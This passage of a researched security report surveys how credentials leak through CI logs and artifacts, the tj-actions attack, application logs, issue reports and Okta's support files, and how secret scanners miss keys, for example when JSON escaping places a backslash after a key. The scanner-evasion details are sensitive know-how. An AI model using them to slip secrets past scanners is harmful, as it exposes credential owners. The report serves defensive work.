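*ArtiPACKED* describes how a researcher at Unit 42 searched artifacts from popular open-source projects and found working tokens for several cloud services and many GitHub tokens. The affected projects included some belonging to Google, Microsoft and Red Hat. The GitHub tokens weren't in the projects' code, so a scan of the repositories would not have found them. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells a product that detects this problem.

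Some secrets had leaked through super-linter, a tool that checks code for errors and poor style. With one setting turned on, it wrote a detailed log file that included the job's environment variables, and projects uploaded the file for debugging. The tool's maintainers removed the variables from the file after Unit 42 reported the problem.

Other leaks came from the standard step that copies a project's code to the build machine. By default, this step saved the job's `GITHUB_TOKEN` in a hidden folder, and many projects then uploaded the entire directory, including that folder. Rahal built a small demonstration of a similar mistake, in which a job wrote an OpenAI key to a configuration file for a test and then published the whole folder as an npm package. Testing and publishing in separate jobs would have prevented the leak, because the second job would have started without the file.

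A `GITHUB_TOKEN` expires when its job ends. For a long time people could download artifacts only after the whole workflow had finished, so a token leaked in an artifact had already expired. GitHub then released a new version of the feature that made artifacts available while the workflow was still running. Unit 42 showed that an outsider could sometimes use a leaked token before it expired, and created a harmless branch in a Red Hat project to prove it. GitHub classed the report as informational and left users responsible for checking what they upload.

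Unit 42 says it was able to compromise dozens of projects but doesn't say how many it searched, so there is no rate to compare with the rates for build logs.

### The tj-actions compromise of March 2025

On 14 March 2025, attackers deliberately published other people's secrets in build logs. They did it through an action, a ready-made step that a workflow can borrow from another repository. Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.7% of the 213,854 repositories they studied used at least one such step.

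The action in this case, *tj-actions/changed-files*, lists the files that have changed in a project. Workflows usually refer to an action by a tag, a label such as "v2" that points to a version of the code. Kubo and colleagues describe how the attackers used a compromised access token to point the action's existing tags at malicious code. Projects that relied on a tag then ran this code without changing anything in their own files. The malicious code collected the job's secrets and printed them in the log in an encoded form that masking didn't catch.

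GitGuardian searched its records of public commits from the previous six months and found about 14,000 repositories whose workflow files mentioned the action. But it counted only 1,104 workflow runs during the attack, of which 276 showed signs of exploitation. Those 276 runs came from at most about 2% of the 14,000 repositories.

An action does nothing until a workflow runs it, which explains most of the difference. Workflows typically start when somebody uploads code or proposes a change, so a project with no activity during the attack wasn't exposed. Some projects were also protected because they had "pinned" the action, referring to it by the unique identifier of one commit, which the attackers couldn't redirect. GitGuardian found the action pinned in about 30% of the workflow changes it examined. The earlier study by Koishybayev and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of repositories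 followed GitHub's advice on pinning, but that was a much stricter test because it covered all the actions a repository uses.

The count of 276 may be too low because owners had deleted the logs of 256 runs, following security advice, before GitGuardian looked. Owners presumably had more reason to delete logs that contained secrets. Even if all 256 runs had been exploited and none were already counted, the total would be 532, which is small compared with 14,000 repositories.

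The logs exposed 603 secrets, of which 466 (77%) were temporary GitHub tokens. These expire when the job ends, or after 24 hours at most. GitGuardian suggests that the attackers would have struggled to collect tokens from public logs that quickly and may have been targeting one particular project. The other 137 secrets included Amazon keys, passwords for the software registry Docker Hub, and credentials for cloud.gov, a US government hosting service. Fifteen of the affected runs had no secrets to leak.

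When GitGuardian tested the secrets, it could confirm only 1% as valid, or about six. It credits owners who cleaned up quickly, but most of the secrets would have expired anyway. Even if all six were among the 137 that would not have expired, only about 4% of those still worked. GitGuardian's retests showed that secrets leaked in public code tend to stay valid much longer. The attack was widely publicised, with clear instructions to replace keys, whereas someone who leaks a key by accident may never find out.

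Temporary credentials limit the damage in either case. GitHub recommends that jobs log in to cloud services through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets a job obtain a short-lived token each time it runs. The owner doesn't have to store a permanent cloud key, and a token that gets into the log soon stops working.

### Accidental leaks on GitHub Actions

There appears to be no published measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how often ordinary GitHub Actions jobs print secrets by accident. The tj-actions figures don't measure this, because they cover secrets that malicious code was written to print.

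A study of accidental leaks in GitHub Actions logs would be harder than the ones on Travis CI, but possible. Aqua Security pointed out that Travis CI was unusual in letting anyone fetch logs by counting up through their ID numbers, while other services tend to require a customer or application identifier. GitHub also normally deletes logs after 90 days. But GitGuardian collected logs from a list of repositories after the tj-actions attack, and a researcher could do the same with a random list and look for accidental leaks.

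Secrets leaked in 0.14% of Travis CI logs, but this rate is a poor guide to GitHub Actions. It dates from 2023, and most of the secrets behind it leaked through Travis CI's own display setting. GitHub also recognises a different set of unregistered secrets than Travis CI does.

The closest recent work looks at workflow files instead of logs. Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, compared the 2022 and 2024 versions of 18,938 workflows from 5,246 active and fairly popular repositories. They counted the places where a workflow uses a secret without first putting it in an environment variable. They consider this a risk because the job could then print the secret or send it elsewhere. The 2024 versions had 2,617 such cases, in 1,138 workflows (6%). The 2022 versions had 2,345, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

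Many of these opportunities for a leak may never lead to one. GitHub's documentation allows workflows to pass secrets as inputs as well as environment variables, and masking would hide many of the values if a job did print them. The method also misses leaks from correctly written workflows. A secret in an environment variable passes Huang and Lin's test, but a program can still read the variable, reformat the value and print it in an error message.

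## Secrets in application logs, bug reports and support files

Programmers usually log error messages for colleagues who run the same system. People paste output into bug reports for the project's maintainers, and customers send a supplier recordings of faults for its support engineers to open. These intended readers are unlikely to misuse a password, so the risk comes mainly from anyone else who can read the same text.

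### Log statements that print secrets

A log statement is a line of code that writes a message to a log. The message typically combines fixed text with the current values of some variables, and the programmer writes the statement before knowing what those values will be.

In *Towards Secure Logging*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the issue trackers of open-source projects and found 949 reports about logging, from 93 projects. They kept the 101 that clearly described a security problem and had a known solution, and sorted them into four categories.

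| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improper redaction or masking | 43 | Kafka, a messaging system, printed the value of a misspelled password setting |
| Sensitive information exposure | 38 | Samza, a data-processing system, printed its whole configuration |
| Insecure storage and access | 13 | Camel, which connects applications, recorded commands and their arguments in its ordinary log |
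| Exposure through error messages | 7 | Hive, a database system, included the data it was processing in its errors |

In 36 of the 43 redaction cases, masking was missing or came too late. In the other seven, the program had masking, but it failed. The categories also overlap, since Samza's configuration would have been harmless if the program had masked the passwords in it.

Yuan and colleagues classed 20 of the 101 cases as leaks of credentials, while others exposed personal data or details of a system's design. One case concerns Kafka's store of messages, which is called a log but isn't debug output. The sample contains only problems that somebody noticed and reported, so it can't show how common such problems are.

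Kafka's masking failed because it depended on recognising the name of a setting, whereas GitHub Actions hides known values whatever they are called. If an operator typed `pasword` instead of `password`, Kafka printed a warning that the setting was unknown and included its value. The operator needed only the misspelled name to find the mistake.

In another case, Hive had code to redact confidential details from database queries, but it logged each query before running that code. Checking only that the redaction code existed would not have revealed the problem.

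A harmless-sounding variable name can also hide a secret. *Defects4Log* (2025), a collection of faults in logging code, includes a Hive log statement that printed the old and new values of a changed setting. The new value was in a variable called `confVal`, which a developer pointed out could hold a web address containing a password. The collection has 16 cases of programs printing whole objects or configurations without removing the sensitive parts, and seven of credentials logged directly. Yuan and colleagues found more credential leaks (20) than leaks of configuration data (seven), though many cases could fit either category.

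### How well language models found and repaired the faults

Yuan and colleagues asked eight language models to decide whether the faulty code had a security problem, name the category and suggest a repair. On average, the models named the right category in 12.9% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the model and how much help it had. The best result came from DeepSeek-V3 when it could also read a human description of the bug, which a reviewer looking for undiscovered bugs wouldn't have. Without extra help, no model scored above 41.6%.

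That is roughly what a program would score by answering "improper redaction or masking" every time. But the test probably understates how often the models detected leaks. Without extra help, DeepSeek-V3 correctly categorized 79.5% of the sensitive information exposure cases but only 7.5% of the redaction cases. A password printed without masking fits both categories, so a model could detect the leak and still be marked wrong.

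The repair results support this reading. DeepSeek-V3 suggested a repair for all 101 cases, and the researchers judged 84 of them effective, although the model had named the right category in only 42. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-32b, suggested only 36 repairs, of which 27 were effective.

Yuan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models struggle to repair this kind of code reliably. They base this partly on how closely each repair resembles the developer's own, a measure on which DeepSeek-V3 averaged 69.3% at best. The manual check is better evidence, because two good repairs can look quite different.

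Every piece of code in the test had a fault, so the results don't show how often the models would wrongly flag sound code. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Passwords in internal logs at Twitter and Facebook

Large companies have made the same mistakes with their users' passwords. A well-run website stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that can't practically be turned back into the original. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. But the password arrives in readable form, so a log statement that runs before the hashing can record it.

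This happened at Twitter in 2018. Parag Agrawal, then its chief technology officer, explained that "passwords were written to an internal log before completing the hashing process" (Krebs on Security, 2018). Twitter removed the passwords and asked all its users to consider changing theirs. It said that nobody appeared to have accessed the log improperly (Fortune, 2018).

Facebook disclosed a similar problem the following year. In *Keeping Passwords Secure*, Canahuati (2019) estimated that the company would notify hundreds of millions of users of Facebook Lite, a version of the app for places with poor connections, and tens of millions of other Facebook users. A month later he added that the problem had also affected millions of Instagram users.

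Details of this case come from an investigation by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024), which supervises Facebook's parent company, Meta, under EU privacy law. Facebook had code to remove passwords before they reached its logs, but that code ran on its main servers. Facebook Lite's separate servers were supposed to pass data to the main servers before anything was logged. After a code change in November 2018, the Lite servers began logging some of this data directly, including passwords.

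A Facebook engineer found a small set of passwords in an error log on 7 January 2019 and a much larger set on 31 January. The company eventually found passwords in about 109 data tables. Any employee with a business reason could have opened 57 of those tables, and around 3,850 employees had run queries that returned user data of some kind.

Facebook reviewed about 118,000 queries and found no evidence of abuse. It had access records for 96.4% of the data sources, so this evidence is fairly strong but incomplete. The passwords were inside longer strings of data and most were unlabeled, which made them harder for both a dishonest employee and Facebook itself to find.

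Facebook argued that accidentally logging the passwords wasn't a personal data breach. It said its password policy covered only passwords stored on purpose, so the logging hadn't broken it, and that not every logged password was personal data. The Data Protection Commission disagreed, and found that making passwords available to employees who weren't supposed to have them was itself unauthorised disclosure. It fined Meta €91 million: €75 million for inadequate security, €8 million for failing to report the larger incident within 72 hours, and €8 million for failing to document the two incidents.

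Facebook estimated that about 98% of the logged Facebook Lite passwords were in tables that deleted their data within 90 days. The deletion limited how long an employee could find those passwords, but a copied password would have kept working until its owner changed it.

Facebook later built a version of its password-removing code for the Lite servers. It also added rules to a tool that checks all new code, to help catch statements that might log passwords.

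These protections work only on text that passes through them, so they don't cover a password that a coding agent reads directly from a configuration file.

### Why people paste secrets into bug reports

People report bugs on GitHub by opening an issue, a page where they describe the bug and discuss it with the project's maintainers. Anyone can read a public project's issues.

A good bug report contains what a maintainer needs to reproduce the fault, and this is often where the secret is. Suppose the developer in the invented database case suspects a bug in the database software and opens an issue about it. The maintainers will want the exact command and its complete output, so the developer pastes both:

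`psql postgres://reports:tulip-4471@db-test.example.com/orders`

The maintainers need to see the form of the address, but the password in it can be made up. People also expose secrets when they paste web requests and logs that contain them. A stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when a program failed and often comes with the error message, can expose secrets too.

*Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 software practitioners about how they find secrets in issue reports. Thirty-six checked by eye, 14 noticed only when somebody told them, and none used an automated tool. The most common explanation for the leaks was that people didn't know what counted as a secret, followed by time pressure. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, so the answers are suggestive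 at most.

### Finding secrets in issue reports

For the main part of their study, Ahmed and colleagues searched GitHub for issues containing words such as "token" and "api key". They then applied 761 text patterns originally written to find secrets in source code. This produced 54,148 candidate strings from 50,680 issue reports. The researchers read each candidate in context and judged 5,881, about 11%, to be real secrets.

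The other 89% included placeholders, masked values and random-looking identifiers. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test whether any secret was live, and some of their labels were debatable, such as counting the password `airflow` for Apache Airflow as a secret although it is a common default. A researcher who hadn't taken part in the original labelling checked 1,000 candidates and agreed on 994, so the labels were at least consistent.

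Bug reports accounted for 32.4% of the leaks and security issues for 20.5%. Another 39.3% came from a mixed group that included failed builds and software setup problems. The smallest repositories had about 0.31 leaks each and the largest about 0.32, while those in between had fewer. These figures don't really support Ahmed and colleagues' suggestion that smaller projects are more prone to leaks.

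The researchers then compared ways of separating the real secrets from the rest, using 8,123 candidates set aside for testing. They gave the language models each candidate with a short extract of the surrounding text. In the results, precision is the share of alerts that were real secrets, and recall is the share of real secrets found.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patterns alone | 6.8% | 100% |
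| Patterns and a test for randomness | 11.2% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o, with a few examples | 70.5% | 92.9% |
| CodeBERT, trained for the task | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Qwen-7B, trained for the task | 94.8% | 94.1% |

The patterns' perfect recall means little, because every candidate had to match a pattern to be included. Ahmed and colleagues read 500 randomly chosen reports and found no secrets that the patterns had missed. That is reassuring, but a sample of 500 could easily contain no missed secrets even if one report in 1,000 had one.

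The models' advantage in precision is more convincing. A pattern can match a key's format, but the surrounding words often show whether the key is real. In a sentence that begins "you can use dummy credentials like", a correctly formatted key is probably harmless. After training on the researchers' examples, CodeBERT did better than GPT-4o, a much larger model. CodeBERT and Qwen-7B can each run on a single consumer graphics card, so a company could check its reports without sending them to an outside model provider.

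Qwen-7B missed 52 of the 888 real secrets in the test and wrongly flagged 46 of the 7,235 harmless strings. The approach did less well when Ahmed and colleagues tried it on 1,489 issue reports from 178 other repositories. Thirty of the reports contained real secrets. It found 26 of them but also raised 25 false alarms, so only about half of its alerts were correct. The researchers' headline score of 81.6% for this trial obscures the false alarms because it averages the results for secrets and harmless strings. The score for secrets alone was 64.2%.

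Part of the drop came from real secrets being rarer, at 2% of cases instead of 11%. If Qwen-7B had been as accurate as in the first test, about three quarters of its alerts would still have been correct. The rest came from a higher rate of false alarms, so the model was also worse at judging unfamiliar reports.

The 2% figure depends on how the researchers chose the issue reports. The 178 repositories include well-known projects such as Redis, so they must have far more than 1,489 reports between them. There is still no good estimate of the share of issue reports in general that contain a secret.

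Most detection tools look for secrets that are already public. *IssueGuard* (2026) presents a tool for preventing leaks in GitHub issues in real time. It is better to intervene before a report is published, because afterwards its author can remove a secret but can't tell who has already copied it.

### Okta's support system in 2023

People are more willing to send support files because these files are usually private. Okta, which manages logins for other organisations, routinely asked customers with a technical problem to upload an HTTP Archive (HAR) file. A HAR file records a browser's traffic with a website, and a support engineer can use it to reproduce the problem.

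*Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023) explains that HAR files can contain cookies and session tokens. A website gives the browser a session token after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. Someone who copies the token can often use the site as the user without the password. If the customer is an administrator, the HAR file may contain an administrator's session token.

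From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an attacker had access to files in Okta's support system belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of the total. Some were HAR files containing session tokens, which the attacker used to take over sessions at five customers (Bradbury, 2023, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*). Okta doesn't say how many of the files contained working tokens, so the share that was misused is unknown. After Okta revised its account, Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the attacker had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all users of the support system.

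The attacker got in with the username and password of a service account (an account meant for software) that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the service account's password had been saved to that profile. Okta thinks the attacker most likely broke into the employee's Google account or a personal device. The service account gave the attacker access to a collection of other credentials, which customers had uploaded for a different purpose.

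The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, but Okta at first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. For 14 days, Okta also missed the downloads in its own logs. The attacker had opened files from the system's general list, which created a different type of log entry from opening them within a support case. Okta's investigators were looking only for the support-case entries. They found the downloads after another customer, the security company BeyondTrust, gave them an IP address that the attacker had used.

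Okta disabled the service account and revoked the tokens in the stolen files. It also blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on work laptops and added monitoring to the support system. It introduced an option, which customers had to turn on themselves, that requires administrators to log in again if their network location changes.

Revoking the stolen tokens stopped them from working, and the network option makes an administrator's token less useful to anyone who steals one later. None of the changes removes tokens from the files that customers upload. Okta advised customers to remove credentials, cookies and session tokens from a HAR file before sharing it, which leaves the job to people who are already trying to fix another problem.

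## What tests of secret scanners show

Secret scanners automate the kind of search that Okta left to its customers. Most of the leak counts for GitHub and Travis CI came from scanners, so those counts depend on what scanners can recognise. Researchers have mostly tested scanners on source code, so the results are an imperfect guide to how scanners perform on debug output.

### How scanners recognise a secret

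Most scanners start by looking for known patterns. Many services give their keys a fixed prefix. A classic GitHub token, for example, is `ghp_` followed by 36 letters and digits. A scanner describes this format with a regular expression, a pattern that defines a set of strings, and reports any text that matches.

*Secrets Story* (2025), published by Semgrep, which sells a scanner, describes two common ways to reduce false alarms. One is to require a word boundary, so the key can't directly touch another letter, digit or underscore. The other is to require a nearby keyword, such as the name of the service. Keywords also help tell services apart, since DeepSeek keys and older OpenAI keys both begin with `sk-`.

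Passwords have no fixed format. Scanners therefore look for a word such as "password" followed by an equals sign or colon, and then check whether the value looks random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the string that each different character makes up. In the invented password `tulip-4471`, the digit 4 makes up a fifth of the string and eight other characters make up a tenth each:

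H = 0.2 × 2.32 + 8 × 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 3.12

Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, has an entropy cutoff of 3.5 for generic secrets, according to the security company Aikido, so it would ignore this password. No password shorter than 12 characters can pass, because even 11 different characters score only 3.46. Long phrases pass easily. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compares the phrase `ThisIsAReallyLongString` with a random-looking string of 47 characters, and both score about 4.1.

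*Rare Not Random*, an essay by the creator of Gitleaks, proposes a different measure: the average number of characters per token. Tokens are the pieces, drawn from a fixed vocabulary, into which language models split text. A common word may be a single token, while a random string breaks into many short ones, so a low average suggests a secret. On CredData, a public collection of labelled credentials, this measure had a precision of 57.3% and a recall of 98.6%, compared with 21.1% and 70.4% for entropy. An extra filter for ordinary words raised precision to 80.4% and lowered recall to 95.8%. The test used only strings that had already matched a pattern, so these figures don't describe a whole scanner. The creator has since built the measure into Betterleaks, a successor to Gitleaks (Help Net Security's *Betterleaks*).

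Some scanners also test each possible secret on the service that would have issued it. For example, GitHub's API accepts a working token and returns an error for an invalid one. This removes most false alarms, but it sends the string to an outside server, which may be the wrong one. Semgrep points out that Stripe and APIDeck both use keys that start with `sk_live_`, so a scanner could send one company's key to the other.

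Language models can use context to classify candidate secrets, as in the tests on GitHub issue reports. In *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, Biringa and Kul (2025) used two older models, BERT and GPT-2, to turn candidates into lists of numbers, then trained a classifier on those lists. On CredData, the classifier beat the best earlier tool by 13% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. They chose small models partly so that the detector could run on a build server.

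### Push protection

A scanner is most useful before a secret becomes public. Developers can install a pre-commit hook, a check on their own computer that rejects a commit if it seems to contain a secret. GitHub's push protection does a similar check when a developer uploads commits. If it blocks the upload, the developer has to remove the secret from the commit and try again.

When a scanner blocks uploads, a false alarm interrupts somebody's work, so it makes sense to block only strings with a distinctive format, though this misses some secrets. Semgrep found that GitHub's push protection missed OpenAI keys that directly touched other letters or digits. Newer OpenAI keys all contain `T3BlbkFJ`, which is distinctive enough that a scanner shouldn't need a word boundary to recognise them. Semgrep recommends a more thorough scan after the upload, when a false alarm is less disruptive.

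Push protection also can't catch a secret that reaches a transcript without a commit, as in the invented database repair.

### Nine tools compared in 2023

Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on 818 public GitHub repositories. The benchmark had 97,479 candidate strings, of which researchers had labelled 15,084 by hand as real secrets. Removing duplicates left 4,457 secrets. The recall figures below give the share of those 4,457 that a tool found anywhere in the right repository.

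| Tool | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GitHub's scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| Unnamed commercial tool | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | 17% |
| Whispers | 416,516 | 0.6% | 38% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | 67% |

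The table covers old versions of the tools, so it is mainly of historical interest. It shows that the tools' results differed widely, and that a tool with high recall could still produce too many alerts to be usable. A team would have had to read about 320 SpectralOps alerts to find one real secret.

The scores are also imprecise. The study counted an alert as false if the string wasn't in the benchmark, even if it was a real secret. For GitHub's scanner, the study counted 1,292 correct alerts but credited the tool with finding 1,606 different secrets. The researchers matched strings by approximate similarity, so one alert could apparently count as several secrets. GitHub's true recall was probably lower than 36%.

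The best tool depended on the type of secret. TruffleHog found 65 of the 66 secrets in the database and server address category, and Gitleaks found 27. Gitleaks found 51 of the 60 passwords, and TruffleHog found 10. ggshield missed some secrets because it skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, although HTML was one of the five file types with the most secrets.

### Punctuation next to a key

Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, tested how much the text around a key affects whether scanners detect it. Mishra generated fake keys from scanners' rules and put them in 12 settings, including a quoted value, a configuration file, a function call and a web address. The scanners tested were Gitleaks, TruffleHog and one that Mishra wrote.

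For the overall comparison, Mishra used 400 fake keys of ten types and 700 harmless lines. Gitleaks found 80% of the keys in the first version of this test set and 90% in the second, in which the fake JSON Web Tokens (a common kind of login token) had a realistic internal structure. TruffleHog found 60% in both. Neither raised a false alarm. Each scanner found either every key of a given type or none, so 80% means eight of the ten types. Mishra concludes that the test is too small to rank the tools. Gitleaks raised 12 alerts and TruffleHog 27 on the code of three open-source Python projects, in which Mishra found no real leaks.

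Gitleaks can miss a key because of the character immediately after it. Mishra tried sixteen characters, and eight caused Gitleaks to miss keys: the comma, closing parenthesis, closing square bracket, closing brace, ampersand, slash, angle bracket and question mark. Its rules for many keys accept only a few endings, such as a quotation mark, a space or a semicolon. This affected six of the nine key types it could detect, including Amazon, Google and Stripe keys. For example, Gitleaks found an Amazon key in quotation marks but missed the same key inside a function call's parentheses.

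Debug output often contains these characters. A logged web address may have an ampersand after the secret, and Java prints a group of settings in the form `{key=value, region=eu}`, with a comma or brace after each value.

Punctuation did not hinder TruffleHog, but it detected many more keys when related credentials appeared together. It found 66.7% of keys that stood alone, 83.3% of those next to their companion secret, and 100% when a file held several credentials. In a realistic settings file, it found 82.8%. For Amazon keys, the detection rate rose from zero to 100% when the secret key appeared beside the key ID. The output of `env` would often include both, whereas a command that prints a single variable would not. Mishra ran TruffleHog with its live checks switched off, and leaving them on might change the results.

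Mishra's own scanner missed some keys that ended in a hyphen, including about one SendGrid key in 64, because a hyphen followed by a quotation mark doesn't count as a word boundary. Semgrep found the same fault in how other scanners handled NVIDIA keys.

Such faults survive because developers usually test rules on a few typical examples. GitLab's *Rule Development Process*, for instance, calls for up to five matching samples from public sources. If all five have quotation marks around the key, the tests won't cover a key followed directly by a comma.

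### 194 secrets in production web code

A scanner that reads a project's source code can miss secrets that the build process adds later. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) examined the JavaScript that one organisation's websites sent to visitors' browsers. Of about 2,000 web applications, 113 exposed live credentials. Gorijala used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and a manual search to compile a benchmark of 194 secrets from these applications, then ran nine scanners on it.

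| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| SecretSifter | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| TruffleHog | 89.9% | 36.6% |
| SecretFinder | 4.3% | 32.5% |
| JSluice | 41.1% | 32.0% |
| Titus | 78.4% | 20.6% |

The other four found 12 secrets or fewer. SecretSifter is Gorijala's own tool. Its published rules predate the benchmark, and Gorijala gave four of its competitors extra rules for the most common secrets in the data. Still, Gorijala tests websites like these and is likely to have written a tool that suits them. All the data also come from one organisation that relies heavily on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

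Gorijala's figures imply that the nine scanners together missed 43 of the secrets, or 22%, because SecretSifter missed 43 and the other eight found none of those. The study's main result is that the scanners missed 27, or 13.9%, but this counts only the secrets that Claude Opus 4.7 also missed and that only the manual search found.

Claude found 166 of the 194, but this isn't a fair measure of a language model's performance because the benchmark includes Claude's own findings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 applied the same definition of a secret and agreed with 207 of Claude's 247 candidates. Some of the disagreement may be because Claude had the websites' full code, while GPT-5.5 had only each candidate with its name and some context.

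Nearly every tool did badly on certain types of secret. Only SecretSifter found the 37 encrypted credentials, although they all begin with the same characters. The benchmark also includes 54 keys for an Azure service, each made up of 32 hexadecimal digits, as are many harmless identifiers. SecretSifter found all 54, one other tool found four and the rest found none. This is odd because Gorijala had added rules to four of the tools, including one for exactly this format. The study attributes the misses to the tools' standard rules, which doesn't explain why the added rule failed. The result would be more convincing if somebody reproduced it.

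### What changes in logs and transcripts

None of these three tests used logs or agent transcripts. Mishra expects text encoding to reveal further faults but didn't test it. The problem is easy to demonstrate with a real scanner rule.

Transcripts are often stored as JSON, which puts text between double quotation marks. JSON adds a backslash before any quotation mark inside the text (`\"`) and represents a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n (`\n`).

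Microsoft's *Google API key* gives a made-up sample key, `AIzaefgh0123456789_-ABCDEFGHIJKLMNOPQRS`. Debian's *gitleaks.toml*, a set of Gitleaks rules distributed with GitLab's software, has this rule for such keys, shown here without the extra backslashes that the file format requires:

```
(?i)\b(AIza[0-9A-Za-z-_]{35})(?:['|\"|\n|\r|\s|\x60|;]|$)
```

The rule requires a word boundary, then `AIza` and 35 more characters, then either the end of the text or a character listed in the last pair of square brackets. That list includes both kinds of quotation mark, white space and the semicolon, but not the backslash, since the backslashes in the rule only begin escape sequences.

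Suppose an agent prints a program's settings while looking for a fault:

1. **The program prints the key.** The output is `"maps_key": "AIza…QRS"`, with the full key in place of the dots. A quotation mark follows the key, so the rule would match here.
2. **The harness saves the output.** Inside the JSON transcript, the line becomes `\"maps_key\": \"AIza…QRS\"`.
3. **A scanner reads the transcript as plain text.** The next character after the key is now a backslash. The rule doesn't match, and the scanner reports nothing.

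Other common forms of output give similar results:

| Text in the stored file | Match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `"AIza…QRS"` | Yes | A quotation mark follows the key |
| `\"AIza…QRS\"` | No | A backslash follows the key |
| `MAPS_KEY=AIza…QRS\nTZ=UTC` | No | A backslash follows the key |
| `done\nAIza…QRS"` | No | The letter n touches the start of the key |
| `"AIza…KLM"` | No | The key is too short |

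The third row shows how the output of `env` would look in a transcript. Mishra quotes the same list of endings from version 8.21.2 of Gitleaks, though newer releases may handle these cases better. A scanner can also avoid the problem by decoding the JSON before searching it.

Semgrep searched GitHub for keys directly next to other letters or digits and found hundreds that still worked. Some followed a `\n`. Others came from notebooks and saved terminal output, where the code that sets the text colour ends in an "m" just before the key. In web addresses, an encoded space (`%20`) has the same effect because it ends in a digit. Every scanning service that Semgrep tested missed the live GitHub tokens. Because Semgrep searched specifically for keys in these positions, its results don't measure what share of all leaked keys scanners miss because of adjacent characters.

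Some scanners now detect secrets encoded in Base64. GitHub began detecting the Base64 form of its own tokens in February 2025 (GitHub, 2025) and extended this to cloud providers' secrets in October (GitHub's *Secret scanning detects Base64-encoded secrets and more*, 2025). GitGuardian has a separate detector for Base64-encoded Google keys, which finds 3.7 keys per million commits (GitGuardian's *Google API Key*).

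Shortened output causes fewer problems. Tools often cut off long output, and a scanner will usually miss a key that has lost its end. This is usually harmless, because an incomplete key can't be used to log in. The cut matters more if it leaves the key intact but removes something the scanner relies on, such as a keyword or the other half of an Amazon key pair.

Passwords are harder to find than keys, even before JSON escaping changes the text. A typical password rule, in the test file *generic.toml* from Debian's Gitleaks package, looks for a word such as "key", "token" or "password", then an equals sign or similar, then a value of at least ten characters with enough entropy. The invented `DATABASE_URL` setting contains none of the rule's keywords, so the rule would miss it. If the agent printed `"password": "tulip-4471"` instead, the keyword would match, but the value's entropy would be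 too low. A long random password would pass the entropy test, but in a transcript the backslash after the word "password" would still prevent a match.

Structured data can also store a keyword separately from its value. In *Passwords inside a Postman Collection JSON file are not detected*, a Gitleaks user describes files that store the word "password" in one field and the password itself in the next.

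### Searching for known secrets

People who know which secrets might leak can search for those exact strings. Simon Willison, a programmer who publishes transcripts of his Claude Code sessions, released a tool for this in April 2026. He writes in *scan-for-secrets 0.1* (2026) that he often worried about revealing an API key in the detailed logs.

The user gives the tool a list of secrets, and it searches a folder for each of them. Besides the original string, it looks for five altered forms, according to PyPI's *Scan for secrets in files you plan to share*:

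- the form used inside JSON strings
- the form used in web addresses, with codes such as `%3D` for an equals sign
- the form used in HTML
- a form with every backslash doubled
- a form with codes in place of accented letters and other non-English characters.

The tool prints the file, the line number and the first four characters of any secret it finds. It can also replace the secrets with the word REDACTED, after asking for confirmation.

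In the worked example, this tool would find the Google key in every row of the table except the last, because the key contains no characters that JSON changes and the surrounding text doesn't affect the match. The tool would also find `tulip-4471`, which has no prefix and too little entropy for the generic rule. False alarms should be rare unless the secret is an ordinary word.

Like the masking that CI services use, the method finds only the secrets on its list. It would miss a colleague's key from an old configuration file, or a key that its owner had forgotten. A pattern search might find such keys because it doesn't need a list of them.

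Base64 isn't among the five altered forms either. Many web services accept a user name and password in this encoding, so a verbose log of a request could contain `reports:tulip-4471` as `cmVwb3J0czp0dWxpcC00NDcx`. Anyone can decode that, but a search for the password would miss it.

The simplest way to give the tool its list of secrets is to put them in the command, but other users of the same machine may then see them in a process listing. Willison instead keeps a file of commands that fetch each secret when the scan starts, so the file doesn't have to contain any secrets.

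It makes sense to use both methods before publishing a transcript, with a known-value search for the user's own secrets and a pattern search on the decoded text for any others. A language model could then look for secrets that both searches missed, but sending the transcript to an outside provider would disclose any secrets still in it.

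## Two studies of agent skills that print credentials

Two studies from 2026 examined the scripts in agent skills, rather than the text they output, and counted how many print credentials. In April, Chen and colleagues, in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, traced most accidental leaks in skills to printing and logging. In November, Li and colleagues concluded that skills rarely print a genuine secret. Both findings can be true, because the first is about the share of leaks that come from printing and logging, and the second is about the share of skills that print secrets. But the studies differ widely on how many skills leak.

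### Why a skill's output matters

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, contains instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts for the agent to run. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, when Claude runs one of these scripts, only the output enters the context window. A script can therefore use an API key to log in to a service without the model receiving the key, as long as the script doesn't print it.

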